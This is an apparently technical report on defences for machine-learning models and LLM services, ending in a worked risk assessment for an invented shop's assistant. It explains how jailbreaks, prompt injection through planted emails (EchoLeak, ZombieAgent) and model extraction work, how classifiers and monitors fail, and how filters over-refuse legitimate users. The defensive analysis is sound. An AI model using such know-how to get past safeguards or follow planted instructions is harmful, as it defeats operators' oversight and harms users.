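Gradient confusion did best, but the comparison doesn't show how well it withstands adapted attacks. Without adaptation, the version of Square Attack that limits the change to each pixel succeeded 33.8% of the time against it, and the version that limits the overall change succeeded 12.4% of the time. Javeri and colleagues don't specify which version they adapted, so adaptation either made no difference or more than doubled the attack's success. Averaging was also unlikely to help, because gradient confusion isn't random, and nobody tried an attack designed for it. The researchers didn't test label-only attacks either, which gradient confusion can't affect because it leaves every label unchanged.

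The calculation adds about 15% to the time per answer, but the larger drawback is for users who rely on the scores, because the defence changes them. On ImageNet, the adjustments to a picture's scores added up to 0.58 on average, the most of the five defences compared. A change of that size could, for example, lower the top label's score from 0.90 to 0.61 and raise the other labels' scores by a total of 0.29. Someone who reads only the label won't notice, but the doctor in the earlier example would be misled.

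### Differential privacy

All the measures so far make an attack slower without guaranteeing anything about the result. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a guarantee, though only for the records in a dataset. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a model, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

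P(M(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. The term δ allows the change to slightly exceed the limit set by ε, and it should be far below one divided by the number of records.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of applying differential privacy to machine learning. The first, DP-SGD, limits how much any single example can influence each update of the model during training and adds noise to the update. The guarantee covers the finished model. Answering a query doesn't use the training data again, so an answer can't reveal more about a record than the model already does. The guarantee therefore stays the same however many queries an attacker makes, and it would hold even if the attacker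 stole the parameters.

In the second, PATE, the operator divides the private data among many "teacher" models, has them vote on each query, and adds noise to the vote count before answering. Each answer therefore draws on the private data and weakens the privacy guarantee. If each answer is (ε, δ)-private, k answers together are (kε, kδ)-private. With ε = 0.1 per answer, 10 answers bring the total ε to 1, and 100 bring it to 10. A tighter theorem lowers the total for 100 answers to about 5.9, but adds 0.00001 to δ. Users can pool their answers, so the operator has to count everyone's queries together, and a busy service would reach its privacy limit in seconds. The operator therefore usually has the teachers answer a limited number of queries, trains a "student" model on the results, and lets the public query only the student.

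The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the results that make an attacker conclude that a record was in the training data. Then

true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) × false-positive rate + δ.

For ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or 0.27%. No attack can identify a larger share of the training records at that false-positive rate, however many queries it makes. If half the candidates were in the training data, at most about 73% of the records an attack flagged as training data would be flagged correctly. By comparison, LiRA identified 5.6% of the training records at that false-positive rate with one query to an ordinary CIFAR-10 model.

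| ε | Largest possible true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 4, the guaranteed limit on an attack's success is barely better than what LiRA achieves against an undefended model, and at ε = 8 it rules out almost nothing. (The last row comes from applying the definition to the "no" verdicts.) Real attacks usually do much worse than the limit, so training at ε = 8 may still help, but the defender is then relying on tests instead of a proof.

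Small values of ε make a model less capable. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, was among the largest trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has an ε of 2, and Google described it as roughly as capable as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. Its guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A fact that appears in many sequences gets much weaker protection, because ε grows in proportion to the number of records that contain it. A hospital with ten records per patient should therefore define the guarantee per patient.

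Differential privacy also protects only the training data. A model trained this way is no harder to jailbreak, and an attacker can still copy its general behaviour.

### Charging by information revealed

Rate limits and prices usually treat all queries alike. Dziedzic and colleagues proposed requiring users to spend more computing time on queries that reveal more.

1. The service estimates how much each answer reveals, using PATE's measure. An answer costs little if the teachers agree and more if they disagree, which tends to happen with unusual inputs.
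2. It adds this to the user's total and compares the total with what a normal user would have reached after the same number of queries.
3. It sets the user a puzzle, which is to find a text ending that gives a hash with a certain number of leading zeros. Each additional binary zero doubles the expected work, but the service can check a solution with a single hash.
4. The larger the gap between the two totals, the harder the puzzle. The user gets the answer after solving it.

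The table shows the results for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy.

| Who is asking | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with similar pictures (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Attacker with other pictures (Knockoff) | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
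| Attacker with generated pictures (DataFree) | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles made the Knockoff attack about 170 times slower without changing the service's accuracy. But the most successful attacker was slowed by only 24%, about as much as a normal user, because their pictures looked like a normal user's. The defence therefore works against attackers who lack suitable data.

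The puzzle adds almost no delay to a one-query attack, because its difficulty depends on the user's accumulated excess over a normal user. On CIFAR-10, each Knockoff query adds an average of about half a unit to that excess. In the published setting, the target time for the puzzle rises by 0.75% per unit, so one such query adds about 0.4% and twenty add about 8%. An attacker can also open a new account and start again from zero. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately to prevent this, but leave it for future work.

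The puzzles waste energy, and people with slow computers wait longer. The service also has to know what normal use looks like. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction* could assume that honest users send pictures like those in the training data. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) explains why this fails for encoders. Their users may have any task in mind, so almost any query could be legitimate. Encoders also don't return probabilities, which makes it harder to calculate what an answer reveals. Almost any query to a general chatbot could probably be legitimate too.

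A later defence for encoders, Bucks for Buckets, avoids some of this. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes how the defence tracks the share of the encoder's output space that a user's queries cover. A customer who sorts photos of shoes covers a small part of that space, while someone copying the whole encoder has to cover most of it. A single query covers only one point, so here too a one-query attacker looks like a customer who uses the encoder very little.

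### Inputs that already work

Measures that restrict or distort outputs don't stop an attacker who already has a working input. If a picture prepared on a surrogate makes a filter answer "allowed", rounding the score or using gradient confusion won't change that answer, because neither defence changes the filter's labels. A published jailbreak still produces a forbidden answer when the model's reasoning is hidden, and an agent that follows planted instructions will still do so when its token probabilities are hidden.

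Noise strong enough to change labels can spoil a prepared input by chance. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, the three-quarters setting changed 42.6% of the classifier's labels. If the noise changes a prepared input's label no more often than average, the input still gets the label the attacker intended 57% of the time. With new noise for each query, an attacker who sends the input twice succeeds at least once 82% of the time.

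## Stopping or containing a single request

An attacker who already has a working input needs to send it only once. The defender can train the model to resist such inputs, block the request or its answer, or limit the damage a successful attack can do. These measures work even when the attacker sends too few queries for a rate limit to matter.

### Training a classifier on attacked pictures

Adversarial training replaces some or all of a classifier's training pictures with attacked versions. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with its standard form, which nests one search inside another:

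choose θ to minimise the average of [the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's alteration. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. In practice, the developer attacks each batch of training pictures, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the attacked pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit on δ is 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

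Developers have often overestimated how robust their models are. *Auto-ART* reports that when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, most were over 10 percentage points less robust than claimed. RobustBench, a public ranking, now tests every entry with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench at the 8/255 limit, published between 2018 and 2024. The best of the 2024 entries labelled about 94% of ordinary pictures and 74% of attacked ones correctly. A classifier without such training gets almost none of the attacked ones right.

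An attacker with full knowledge of that model could therefore still fool it on about one picture in five that it would otherwise get right. The training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) adds that a model trained against particular attacks can overfit to them. Resistance to small pixel changes is weak evidence of resistance to blurring, cropping or painted patches.

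### What a certificate promises

Tests can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed. A certificate is a proof that no alteration below a stated size changes the classifier's label for one particular input. Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain one for pictures.

1. The service makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
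2. The classifier labels each copy, and the service returns the most common label.
3. If that label wins a share p of the copies, and p is above one half, no alteration smaller than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5, R is 0.64 when the winning label gets 90% of the copies and 1.16 when it gets 99%. The method works because a small alteration shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of votes for each label can't change much.

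The guarantee holds for any number of queries and for an attacker who knows the whole model, so a surrogate doesn't weaken it. But the certified alterations are small. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. An alteration of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture, changes each value by a third of one brightness step. Painting over 1% of the picture and changing each painted value by half its range is an alteration nearly 40 times as large. The classifier also has to run many times for each picture. Since the service estimates p from a sample, there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

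Jailbreaks have no comparable measure of size. An attacker can reword a request completely without changing its meaning, so a proof about small alterations would cover few of the attacks that matter.

### Teaching a language model to refuse

Developers of language models therefore rely on training and testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need eight attempts against Astra for at least an even chance of success, compared with two against Sol. OpenAI chose the tests, and the improvement may be smaller against attacks it did not anticipate.

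Greater general ability doesn't seem to give models this resistance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the stronger safeguards to the effort companies have put into them.

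### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also use separate classifiers to check a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which aims to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals.

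A language model without refusal training uses this list to write thousands of harmless and harmful requests and answers. The developers translate and reword them, add known jailbreak styles, mix in ordinary harmless text, and train the classifiers on the result. They can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples.

One classifier checks the request before the model answers. Another checks the answer as the model generates it, estimating after every token how likely the full text is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer at once. Because this check runs during generation, users with harmless requests don't have to wait for a check of the finished text.

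Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, though some participants did extract harmful information. The prototype also refused far too many legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so that result and the 0.38-point increase shouldn't be quoted as if they described the same system.

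### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design in three ways. An "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own. A lightweight first check examines all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more compute. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe needs almost no extra compute.

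The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
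| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, because the probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

The gain in security is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so luck could account for the difference. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

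Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 study. The table suggests a much smaller improvement, from 0.073% to 0.05%. The two-stage system refused fewer requests than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers recorded which requests they would have refused.

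Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. On a difficult multiple-choice science test, one attack on the older system reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half, though a better attack might remove less.

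These classifiers make a universal jailbreak much harder to find, which makes rate limits more useful. At one query a minute, 198,000 queries take about 137 days. At 4,000 a minute, which Anthropic's standard limits allow, the same number takes about 50 minutes. The provider would therefore still need a stricter limit or quick suspensions, and neither measure would stop someone who copies a finished jailbreak.

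### Independent tests

AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its experts tried to break the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second's.

That protection is often narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. A company that builds on someone else's model therefore can't assume that a strong result for biology covers fraud or harassment. Jailbreak times also varied between models from different companies, from 30 minutes to five hours.

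The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

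These findings don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. Most of the people in Anthropic's tests were bounty hunters, while AISI's staff attack safeguards professionally. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system using automated tools and considerable effort. AISI's times measure expert labour rather than queries, so a defender can't put them into the delay formula. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't prove that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

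### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1 million requests, 10 of which are attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real attacks.

| Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of flags that are genuine |
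|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The consequences of a flag should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Refusing one request is a minor nuisance for most people, so a provider may accept 1,000 mistaken refusals to stop nine serious attacks. Closing an account after a single flag would punish more than a hundred innocent customers for every attacker. Reviewing all 1,009 flags at five minutes each would take an analyst 84 hours, or about two working weeks.

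A second check can reduce that work. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, which an analyst can review in an hour and a half. But both checks must now catch an attack, so the share detected falls from 90% to 81%.

Adding a second check reduces the number of missed attacks if either check can block a request and the two make different mistakes. Requiring both to flag a request before blocking it can let more attacks through than using one check. If a model complies with 8.5% of jailbreak attempts and an independent classifier misses 10% of those, 0.85% of attempts get through. But real safeguards often miss the same attacks, and an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.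 Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone.

False blocks also affect some users more than others. A virologist asks far more questions that resemble misuse than a novelist does, so an average false-block rate of 0.05% can hide a high rate for the people who most need the answers. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. Exempt accounts are worth stealing, so the company pays specialists to watch for leaked access keys. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work that does not appear to involve cybersecurity.

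### Limiting what an agent can do

When an attack gets past the model and its classifiers, the damage depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only writes text can give away dangerous information, while an agent can also send messages, delete files or spend money. The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its current task requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read the inbox, but not to send or delete anything. An instruction planted in an email could still distort the summary, but it could not make the assistant forward the inbox to a stranger.

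EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on three things: the assistant read an outsider's email, it had access to confidential files, and its answer could trigger an outgoing web request. Removing any one of these would have prevented the theft. An operator can, for example, let one agent read the open web without access to private files, and let another use private files without any contact with outsiders. Users lose some convenience, because neither agent can compare a confidential draft with a website.

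OWASP recommends limiting how many tools an agent may use and how many outgoing calls it may make in a session, with tighter limits for agents that read untrusted content. These limits could have slowed the ZombieAgent attack, which leaked data one character at a time, but they do little against a single harmful action, such as a large payment.

For such actions, OWASP recommends a human checkpoint before any irreversible step. This works best when approval requests are rare. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a week and one request in a thousand is malicious, the user sees a malicious one about once every five weeks, among a thousand routine ones, and may well approve it out of habit. A better design reserves approval for a few serious actions and makes the others reversible, for instance by saving drafts or delaying deletion.

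The approval screen should show the actual recipient, amount or file, taken from the system that will carry out the action, because an agent following planted instructions may describe the action misleadingly. Automated tasks also need a safe default when nobody is available to decide. If OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review it, but a task running through the API stops.

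An operator also needs a way to stop an agent that is already misbehaving. OWASP says the method has to work without the agent's cooperation, for example by withdrawing its passwords and keys, disabling its tools or isolating its session. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, since the attacker's text may include an instruction to continue.

### CaMeL: keeping planted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, prevents outside text from choosing the agent's actions, whereas most defences try to recognise planted instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describe how CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the minutes of Monday's meeting and email the summary to Priya.

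1. The first model, which CaMeL calls privileged, sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the minutes, has them summarised, looks up Priya in the address book and sends her the summary.
2. The second model, called quarantined, reads the minutes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. The summary, for instance, carries a label showing that it came from the minutes.
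4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against security rules. It could allow an email to an address from the user's address book but block one to an address found in the minutes.

If the minutes contain a planted instruction to send them to an outsider, the quarantined model may treat it as genuine. But that model can only return text, and the program has no step that would send the minutes elsewhere. If the task requires an address from the minutes, the planted text could supply a false one, and the rules in step 4 would have to catch it.

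The protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is or how often the attacker tries. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, this gap is likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

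CaMeL can't guarantee that the content is true, so planted text can still make the meeting summary false, and Priya may act on it. Somebody also has to write security rules that cover every way data can leave the system. A rule that covered only outgoing email would have missed EchoLeak. The design also suits some tasks poorly. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the actions are supposed to come from the email, and the system has to refuse, ask for approval or give up the separation.

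### Repairing a filter after the first attacks

A provider that discovers a successful jailbreak can train its filter to recognise similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples this takes. They used six types of jailbreak against GPT-4o and two small open models, each protected by an input filter.

For each type, a language model was given one successful jailbreak and wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other forbidden requests. The researchers trained the filter on these and on harmless requests, and set its threshold so that it refused about as many harmless requests as before. The success rate of further attacks of the same types fell by 99.6% on average, and that of variants the researchers had held back fell by 93.6%.

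Without the imitations, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining, averaged over familiar types and variants, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Filters that searched for fixed patterns of text also worked well on familiar attacks, but much less well on variants. The models and attacks date from 2024 or earlier, and attackers who know how the repair works might design jailbreaks to avoid it.

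The repair can't protect anyone until an attack has succeeded and the provider has noticed. Suppose 1,000 people each try a jailbreak once, all of them would succeed without a repair, and the provider repairs the filter after the first 50. About 4 of the other 950 still succeed if they use the same type of attack, and about 61 if they all switch to variants. The first 50 succeed in either case. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it once may never give the provider an example to learn from.

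Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, which isn't always easy. Anthropic wrote in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its other models that it had given such later analysis less priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. It pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part in this programme since May 2025. It also hires companies to search criminal forums for other jailbreaks. If one of the researchers finds a jailbreak before an attacker does, fixing it can protect even the first intended victim.

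A quick repair also helps more when the attacker needs many answers. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a repair in the second week could cut off even the first attacker before the project is complete. Anthropic says it is less confident in its safeguards if one short session is enough, for instance because the attacker leaves with a detailed plan.

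## A worked risk assessment for one service

This example uses an invented online kitchenware shop that runs a customer assistant built on a large provider's language model. The shop's safeguards, test results and losses are also invented, but the query counts follow published measurements where they exist.

The assistant answers logged-in customers in a chat window and reads email sent to the shop's support address. It can look up orders and issue refunds. Each customer account may send 10 chat requests a minute and 500 a day. Email doesn't count towards this limit, because the shop's own software passes each message to the model. About 3,000 emails arrive every day, and 60 of them ask for a refund.

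### What each attack needs

The shop first lists the attacks that could apply and notes why it leaves others out. The assistant doesn't accept pictures, so attacks that use altered images don't apply. The shop hasn't trained a model on customer records, so membership inference would reveal nothing about its customers. For each remaining attack, the shop estimates the number of queries needed and divides it by the rate the limit allows to get the time the attack would take.

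| Attack | Queries needed | Time under the limit | Does the limit bind? | Added measure | How to test it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long search for a reusable jailbreak | 10,000 | 20 days on 1 account; 1 day on 20 | On 1 account, yes; on 20, hardly | One account per payment card; linking of similar accounts | Run the search from 20 accounts | Searches on a surrogate; stolen cards |
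| Short jailbreak | up to 20 | 2 minutes | No | Filter on requests and answers; separate check of every refund | Measure success within 1, 5, 20 and 100 calls | New wordings; false claims that pass the check |
| Copied jailbreak | 1 | none | No | Quick repair of the filter | Run known jailbreaks on every new version | Jailbreaks the shop hasn't seen |
| Planted email | 0 | none | No | Separate check of every refund; replies only to the address on the order | Send several hundred different planted emails | Wrongful refunds of up to $50 |
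| Large refund split into five small ones | 5 | 30 seconds | No | One automatic refund per customer in 90 days | Split claims between chat, email and accounts | Groups of customers who work together |
| Extraction of the assistant's hidden instructions | about 1,000 | 2 days on 1 account | Slightly | No secrets in the instructions | Have testers read the instructions for anything harmful | Competitors may read them |
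| Use of the assistant as a free chatbot, or to copy a skill | 1 to 1,000 or more | up to 2 days on 1 account | Slightly | Refusal of subjects unrelated to the shop | Send unrelated requests and count the answers | Some free use at the shop's expense |

In the first row, the daily cap causes the 20-day delay. With 20 accounts, the attacker needs only one day's allowance from each. Together the accounts can send 200 requests a minute, so the search could finish in 50 minutes.

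The separate check of refunds, an ordinary program between the assistant and the payment system, matters most. It confirms that the customer paid for the order and hasn't already been refunded, and it sends refunds only to the original card. A person has to approve any refund above $50. Automatic refunds stop for the day once they total $3,000, and staff handle any further claims. Honest refunds average $30 each and $1,800 a day in total, so on most days the cap affects nobody.

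None of these rules depends on the model recognising planted instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that it may be impossible to remove prompt injection completely, according to FDD (2026), a US policy institute. The shop should therefore expect some planted emails to work, and should limit what they can do.

### Testing under query budgets

The shop runs its tests on a copy of the service with made-up orders and no real money. A test attack succeeds if the system issues a refund it shouldn't, or if a reply contains another customer's details. The testers can check both in the records, so they don't need a language model to judge whether an answer was harmful.

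The testers should know the safeguards, including the filter's threshold, the refund rules and the assistant's hidden instructions. Real attackers can learn much of this by trial and error or from former employees, so using testers without this knowledge would make the service look safer than it is. At least some testers should also be people who didn't build the assistant, as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends. The document is the central part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks.

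Suppose the testers choose 50 forbidden goals and allow up to 100 calls for each. They achieve 1 goal (2%) on the first call, 3 (6%) within 5 calls, 7 (14%) within 20, and 9 (18%) within 100. A hundred calls take ten minutes under the shop's limit, so the limit would have prevented none of these successes. With only 50 goals, the percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure is about 9% to 31%.

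The result depends on how queries are counted. He and colleagues charge the attack for every answer the target generates, including answers from a warm-up phase, and count each answer in a batch separately. Otherwise an attack that requests ten answers at a time would look ten times as efficient as it is. The shop should also test conversations that build up to a forbidden request over several turns, and count every message. For planted emails, the budget is the number of emails the assistant reads.

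The full test can take 5,000 calls, or ten days on one account, so the shop exempts the testers from the rate limit. It then repeats part of the test from 20 accounts with all limits and suspensions on, which also shows whether the limit works as intended. OWASP warns that the effective limit can differ from the configured one if a service runs several instances of a model. For example, if four servers each keep their own count, one account can send 40 requests a minute and 2,000 a day.

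The shop also needs to know how often the filter would block honest customers, which invented test messages can't show. It runs the filter on ten days of real email with blocking turned off. The filter flags 60 of 30,000 emails, and staff who read them find that all 60 are innocent. The false-block rate is 0.2% overall but 7.5% for refund claims, which make up 45 of the flagged emails and 600 of the total. The shop might raise the threshold for refund claims or send flagged ones to staff instead of blocking them.

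Missed attacks and false blocks need separate figures. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, points out that one kind of error may matter much more to an organisation than the other. A combined measure such as the F1 score can then hide the more important error.

### What a test without successes can support

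Most of the nine successes exploited gaps in the refund rules. The shop closes the gaps and tests again with 300 new attacks, none of which succeeds. Some attacks could still succeed, but the shop can use this result to calculate how high the success rate might be.

The chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

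(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 300 trials it gives an upper bound of 1%, so the test supports only the claim that the success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of this size would still produce no successes 74% of the time.

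The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers wrote only ten different emails and sent each one 30 times. If the assistant always responds to the same email in the same way, the shop has ten independent trials instead of 300, and the exact formula supports only a rate below 26%. He and colleagues tried each fixed template only once because they had set their target models to the least random setting, where a repeat would have added nothing.

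Even 300 independent trials cover only the kinds of attack the testers tried. If nobody wrote a planted email in Polish or hid instructions in an attachment, the 1% figure doesn't apply to those attacks. More trials of the same kinds won't fix this, so beyond a certain point the shop learns more from a new tester than from another thousand emails.

### From rates to expected events

A success rate becomes useful for a decision once the shop multiplies it by the number of attempts. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to cheat the assistant, each makes 5 attempts, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is

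1,000 × 5 × 0.001 = 5.

Each attacker has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding, but if the attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds during the year. At $50 each, five successes cost $250.

The next table combines this calculation with the rule of three.

| Independent trials without a success | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Successes in 5,000 attempts at that rate |
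|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

Although all 300 test attacks failed, the shop should still plan for up to 50 successful attacks a year, which would cost it $2,500. The number of attackers is probably the least reliable figure in the calculation. The shop can start from the number of false claims its staff used to receive, but if the assistant attracts ten times as many attackers, the shop should expect ten times as many successes.

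A rare disaster can also produce the same average. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that somebody publishes an email that always works, and that all 1,000 attackers then use it for all their attempts. The average is still five successful attempts a year, but the actual number is either zero or 5,000. With one automatic refund per customer, the attackers would take $50,000 if nothing else stopped them. The daily cap reduces this to $3,000 if staff notice and switch off automatic refunds within a day. The cap should apply to any 24-hour period, because one that resets at midnight would let attackers use two days' allowance in one night.

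### Signs of a wrong assessment

An estimate of delay that doesn't state how many accounts it assumes is a warning sign. If the shop had tested its limit from only one account, it would have recorded 20 days for the long search and might have considered the risk small. The mistake may later show up in the traffic as a sharp rise in total requests while no single account exceeds its limit.

A success rate reported without the number of attempts can be just as misleading. Suppose the filter's supplier says the filter blocks 98% of jailbreak attempts. An attacker with 100 attempts could have anywhere from a 2% to an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, depending on how independent the attempts are, so the shop needs success rates for several numbers of attempts.

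The shop may also take a lack of alerts as evidence of safety. If its monitor detects 30% of successful attacks and five attacks succeed in a year, there is about a 17% chance that it will miss all five. To measure the detection rate, the shop can send 20 known attacks each month without telling the staff who watch the alerts, then count how many they report. It can also compare refunds for missing parcels with the delivery company's records, which may reveal successful attacks that the monitor missed. OWASP similarly advises combining automated monitoring with user reports and operators' observations, because no single source is sufficient.

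A log can also show few incidents because the shop counts the wrong events. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, including NIST, published practices for incidents with AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as significant action by an agent that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. An action caused by a prompt injection counts as instructed, so a shop that tracked only control incidents could report none in a year when attackers had used planted emails to obtain dozens of refunds. The shop needs to record those refunds as security incidents.

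### Accepting, reducing or avoiding the remaining risk

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks organisations to decide and document how much risk they will tolerate. The shop should do this before it sees the test results, or it may be tempted to choose a tolerance that the assistant already meets. Its directors decide to tolerate up to $5,000 a year in wrongful refunds, but no disclosure of one customer's details to another.

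NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigating (here called reducing), transferring, avoiding and accepting it. It also defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, so the shop has to add up its losses instead of judging each row of the table separately. A cautious estimate is $2,500 for ordinary successes plus $3,000 for one day of a widely shared attack. Each is below the tolerance, but the total of $5,500 is not.

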